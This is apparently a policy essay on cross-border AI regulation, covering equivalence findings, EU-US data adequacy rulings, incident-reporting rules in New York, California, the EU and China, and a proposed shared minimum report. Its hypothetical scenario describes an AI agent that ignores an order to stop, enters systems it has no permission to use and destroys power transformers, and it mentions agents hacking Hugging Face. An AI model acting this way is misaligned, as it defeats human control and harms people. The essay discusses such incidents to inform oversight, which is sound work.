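An equivalence finding is one jurisdiction's decision that another's rules, though different, give as much protection as its own. It takes the most trust because it covers how the other country writes, applies and enforces its rules, as well as the results of particular tests. The regulator stops applying its own rules to anyone who follows the foreign ones, so it depends on foreign officials it can't instruct.

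California's AI law includes a small version of this between the state and the federal government. According to the text on Counsel Stack, an American legal database, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting if its requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates California's law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

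New York has a similar clause, but developers that use it must also send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it, according to IRMI, an American publisher on risk and insurance. The state therefore continues to see what developers report and has some evidence for deciding whether the federal rule still works.

Neither clause covers foreign law, so a state would need new legislation to use one for European or Chinese rules. But the design would suit a cautious first finding between countries. The finding would cover one narrow subject, and the regulator would keep receiving reports and have to withdraw it if the other side's rules weakened.

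In law, withdrawal is easy because the finding is a unilateral decision. In practice, companies will have built their business around it.

### Two data agreements that failed in court

The EU has long used this device in data protection. Companies may send Europeans' personal data freely to a country that the European Commission has found to protect it adequately. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has interpreted "adequately" to mean that protection must be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's own. The court has twice struck down a Commission finding that the United States protects data adequately.

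In 2000 the European Commission found that personal data would be adequately protected in the United States under Safe Harbour, an arrangement in which American companies promised to respect a list of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much data its agencies were collecting. Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and in October 2015 the European Court of Justice declared the Commission's finding invalid. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down in July 2020 because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

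More than 5,000 companies were using Privacy Shield, and the court gave them no grace period. Many switched to standard contract clauses that the Commission had approved for data transfers, but in May 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States under these clauses.

A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It depends on an order by Joe Biden that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and sets up a special court for complaints. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the framework, but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld it in September 2025. The judges considered the facts as they stood in 2023, so they did not decide whether the framework had been weakened in January 2025, when Donald Trump removed three members of the board that oversees American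 surveillance and left it with too few members to take formal decisions. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

Both arrangements failed because of what intelligence agencies did, although their text was mostly about companies. An equivalence finding on AI would have the same weakness more visibly, since the National Security Agency decides which models the American federal framework covers. A European court might ask what else the agency does with its access to those models.

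The Commission defended both findings. A regulator that makes an equivalence finding should therefore expect that a court may end it, even if the regulator still supports it, and should prepare a fallback. For AI, the AI Office could keep a reserve list of European laboratories able to test American models at short notice. The regulator should also check how easily the commitments behind the finding could be undone. A later president can revoke Biden's order, whereas undoing a promise written into a statute would take an act of Congress.

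### One incident under four sets of rules

Even the simpler devices would help in an emergency. Suppose a developer sells a frontier model in New York, California, the EU and mainland China. (It would probably be a Chinese company, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.) Power companies use the model as an agent to maintain their control software.

On March 1, 2027, the model does not stop when ordered to, enters systems it has no permission to use and destroys transformers in China and Belgium by changing settings. Two million people in a Chinese city lose power, and several workers suffer burns. Both American states count this as a critical safety incident because the developer lost control of its model and people were hurt as a result.

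| Rules | First report due | What it must contain | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident has happened | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short, plain description; whether internal use of the model was involved | Optional amendments |
| California | Within 15 days of discovery | The same four items | Optional amendments |
| EU code | Within 2 days of learning that the model was involved | Dates; harm and victims; chain of events; model; evidence of its role; the developer's response; what it recommends authorities do | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
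| China | Within 1 hour for the power company; within 4 hours for most other network operators | Organisation and systems involved; time, place, nature, impact and scale; measures taken and their effects | Missing details soon afterwards; full report within 30 days of resolution |

Both American states also require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty would apply if the model still had access to other power stations.

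The AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The deadlines come from the voluntary code and vary with the harm. Developers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The ruined transformers could take months to replace, so the developer would be wise to assume that the disruption is irreversible. If it turned out not to be, the 5-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would still apply. The final report must analyse the cause and describe any pattern of near misses. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious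 incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The Chinese deadlines come from cybersecurity rules that have been in force since November 2025 and apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services through one. CBL Translations' English version, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, says that an operator that can't yet judge the cause or likely course of an incident may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025), a law firm's note, says only that the rest must follow "promptly".

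The two also differ on whether operators must report minor incidents. Latham & Watkins think that they must report even the lowest of the four grades of severity, while the translation limits the duty to the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a note from another law firm, supports the translation. On either reading, operators must report a power cut affecting more than a million people, because it falls in the second-highest grade. The authority responsible for protecting power networks would have to tell the national internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour of receiving the report.

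The power company, not the developer, would have to file the one-hour report. But the rules also say that operators' contracts must require outside firms that maintain their systems to notify them, which would cover the developer in this case. If the model had damaged only the Belgian transformers, these rules might not have required a report in China, because they cover harm to networks in China rather than AI as such.

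### A minimum report for the incident channel

All four sets of rules require reporters to say, in some form, when the incident happened, what happened and why it is serious. On the American forms, reporters explain the seriousness by giving the reason the incident qualifies, while on the European and Chinese forms they describe the harm or impact. The EU and China also require reporters to identify the system and describe their own response. Any sensible incident description under the American rules would include both.

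A minimum report could therefore have five fields, and for this incident it might read: "On March 1 an AI agent acted outside its instructions and damaged power equipment in China and Belgium. Two million people lost power and several were injured. The agent runs on the model named below. Its developer has cut off its access to all power companies. The cause is not yet known." The last sentence is part of the description field, and would keep the reader from assuming that the cause was being concealed.

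The US-Chinese incident channel could use such a report without any change to domestic law. The developer and the power company would file their usual reports, and an official in their own country would copy the five answers onto the shared form. The government would then decide whether to send it. Companies would not have to write to a foreign government, which matters in China, where the law restricts what they may give foreign authorities.

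State laws already provide the first part of the legal route in the United States. California may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, and New York may pass them to other governmental entities at its discretion. Washington and Beijing could agree on the form as a working arrangement between the offices that run the channel. The EU is outside the channel, but its law lets it issue warnings, and it could send the same five answers to both governments.

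The form would reveal a large difference in reporting speed. In this example, the Chinese government should know within 90 minutes of the power company discovering the incident. If the US government received only the reports that states require, it might wait three days for New York's and more than two weeks for California's. It can't order developers to report sooner without a legal basis, but it can ask them for copies of their reports to the EU, which are due a day before New York's.

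A shared form also helps only if officials receive a report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI notified the European authorities, while officials in California said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The channel would therefore miss some incidents unless companies volunteered reports that their domestic law doesn't require.

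### Low standards, leaks and dishonest tests

Any common minimum may become the most that anyone is asked to do. Companies would have good reason to argue that five answers are enough, and a government that wanted to attract them might agree. The minimum report avoids some of this danger because it copies domestic reports and doesn't replace them. California and New York also show how a legislature can accept another government's rule on the condition that it is at least as strict as its own.

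Under mutual recognition, a developer might take its model to the most lenient tester and use the result everywhere. Aviation largely prevents this by giving the authority in the country of design the main responsibility for certifying an aircraft, so Boeing can't choose its regulator. AI companies can move a training run or a subsidiary more easily than Boeing can move a factory, so regulators would need to decide in advance which of them is responsible for a model, perhaps by where its developer has its headquarters.

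Information that states share can leak, even when they are allies. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had entered its systems and reached confidential documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. A shared collection of AI incident reports would attract spies as well as criminals, particularly if it described how to defeat a model's safeguards. Governments can reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the technical analysis at home and sharing only the minimum report, but another country's engineers may need the details to fix the same fault.

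A regulator's hardest task is to judge whether a rival's results are honest, often with little evidence. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 of them. Only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, but a foreign regulator can't recognise those tests without seeing them.

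Repeating a random sample of a partner's tests would help a regulator detect falsified results. If the regulator repeats one in five tests and the partner has falsified ten results, it has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of catching at least one, assuming that the partner can't predict which tests will be repeated and that a repeat would expose the fraud. Models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones, would be the easiest to check. Checking a closed model would require its developer's cooperation, and no sample would include a secret model that the partner had never tested on the record.
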